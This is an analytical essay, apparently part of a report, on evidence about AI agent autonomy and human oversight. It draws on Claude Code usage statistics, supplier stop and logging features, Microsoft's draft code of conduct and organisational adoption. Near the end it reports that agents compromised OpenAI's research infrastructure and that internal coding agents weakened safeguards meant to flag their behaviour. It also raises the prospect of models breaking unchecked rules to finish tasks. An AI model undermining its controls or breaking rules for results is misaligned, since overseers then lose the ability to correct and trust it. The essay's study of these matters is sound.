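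Hendrycks predicts that people will check an AI's work less as they get used to it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This fits his prediction, although even the more experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

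Part of the difference may come from who the heavy users are. Anthropic looked only at people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day or more. These people may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Those who found the agent untrustworthy may have quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits. Separating these effects would require following the same people over time.

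Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. In a typical session of four turns, that would raise the chance of at least one interruption from about 19% to 31%, assuming each turn is independent. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely anyone is watching.

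Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so it deliberately limits the autonomy of a product whose users could switch to a competitor.

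Human involvement declines as work becomes more complicated. In Anthropic's wider sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. This fits Gwern's argument about delay, since a person who approves every step has far more to approve when an agent writes a compiler than when it edits one line. The decline is also worrying, because people are most likely to miss a mistake afterwards when the work is complicated.

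Most of the actions were harmless. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in the sample, but a person could undo nearly all the others. This pattern fits the rule about when to drop a check, which predicts that autonomy will spread first where errors do little harm. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so there was probably less supervision than the figures show.

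Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, because it says this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data support the claim about reversible actions better than the claim about safety, because the study did not measure whether monitoring an agent catches as many serious errors as approving each action.

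### Permissions, logs and stop buttons

Customers also want to control the agents they buy. A business that lets an agent into its accounts will usually want to limit what the agent can touch, see what it did and be able to stop it. Staufer and colleagues checked whether suppliers' public documents describe such features:

| Feature | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
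| No documented way to stop it, although it runs by itself | 4 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| No monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Some business products let customers stop all their agents at once but give them no way to stop just one.

These facts about supply are only indirect evidence of demand. A supplier might add a stop button because customers asked for it, its lawyers asked for it, or its engineers thought it sensible. Security certificates are better evidence, since suppliers obtain them largely to satisfy business customers. Only five of the 30 products had no documented compliance with security standards, but 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Buyers seem to insist on proof that their data will stay private, and much less on proof that the agent will behave well. If so, competition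 rewards suppliers for providing the kinds of control that customers already know how to request.

HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer records, shows how a supplier can offer both human control and agent autonomy in one product. Customers who set up one of its agents decide which actions need approval, and approval is required by default. They can then have the agent start whenever a record changes and work in the background without approval. In that case, customers make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the agent's tools and permissions.

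Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers in putting human control first, at least on paper. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a draft code for its own models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

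Microsoft, one of the largest suppliers, has announced that it will sometimes accept failure, which counts against the idea that competition leaves suppliers no choice. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, so customers have had no chance to react. The code also doesn't reject autonomy, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio already lets businesses build agents that start work when an email arrives and finish without anyone's involvement.

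The rule about failing will be the hardest to keep. If customers judge models by results alone, as Hendrycks expects, they will prefer a rival's model that finishes more tasks by breaking rules nobody checks. Evidence of whether this happens may be available from 2027.

### Organisations change slowly

If models can already do more than people let them do, people are part of what limits their use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. They still call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

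Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI lags far behind its invention in many fields, often for safety reasons. The history of the telephone exchange supports this argument, since AT&T took decades to install switches that already worked.

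They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks that are open-ended. When their project, CRUX, had leading agents carry out AI research from start to finish, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The trades that have adopted agents fit this account. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a lawyer may need hours to find out whether an agent has misread a contract. Still, the fast growth among lawyers and managers suggests that adoption is slower, but not impossible, where results are hard to check. Some of these people may also be using agents for small programming jobs whose results they can test.

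Slow organisations could weaken or strengthen the selection argument. If every firm must wait for the same clinical trials, a cautious firm loses little by keeping people in charge, and competitive pressure is weak. If only established firms are slow, the pressure is stronger, because a new firm can arrange its work around agents from its first day, while an established one has to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and persuade its managers. The new firm might then replace the established one before the latter has finished changing, so more of the change would come through selection. Kapoor and colleagues are persuasive that bottlenecks exist, but the effect on competition depends on whether new firms face them too.

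OpenAI may be an early example of an organisation with few such obstacles. Its researchers understand the technology and choose their own tools. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher there said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and people are more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice. But the result suggests how strong demand for agents can become once an organisation has adapted to them.

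### Who still sets the goals

Nearly all these figures concern autonomy. They are weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent can run for 45 minutes on a narrow job that someone else has defined. Anthropic tried to separate the two in its June report by listing the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical instruction led to about ten actions, and to about 16 in sessions where Claude did most of the planning.

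People who knew their subject delegated more. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. So autonomy seems to increase when a person can describe exactly what she wants. But the report gives averages over seven months and does not show whether the agent's share of planning was rising. It also leaves out agents that run with no user present, where people probably plan less from moment to moment.

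OpenAI's experience is similar. High-level planning made up a very small part of what its agents wrote, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying "humans are still central to AI development."

Suppliers are nevertheless preparing models for broader instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI is deliberately redesigning its models to use more discretion, which resembles the freedom armies give officers who act on a commander's intention.

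The usage data provide almost no evidence about selfishness, because longer turns and fewer approvals would look the same whether or not the agents were loyal. The incidents at OpenAI are more relevant. Besides the agents that compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to an October OpenAI report cited by EconoTimes. These cases show that agents can undermine the controls on them, but not that doing so helped them spread. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its restrictions.

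To test the prediction of selfishness, researchers would have to measure selfish behaviour in each version of a model and check whether the more selfish versions gained more users or descendants. The family trees of models on Hugging Face don't include behaviour, and Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code don't include descent. A supplier could combine all three kinds of data for its own models, since it knows which version came from which, how each did in safety tests and how many people kept using it.
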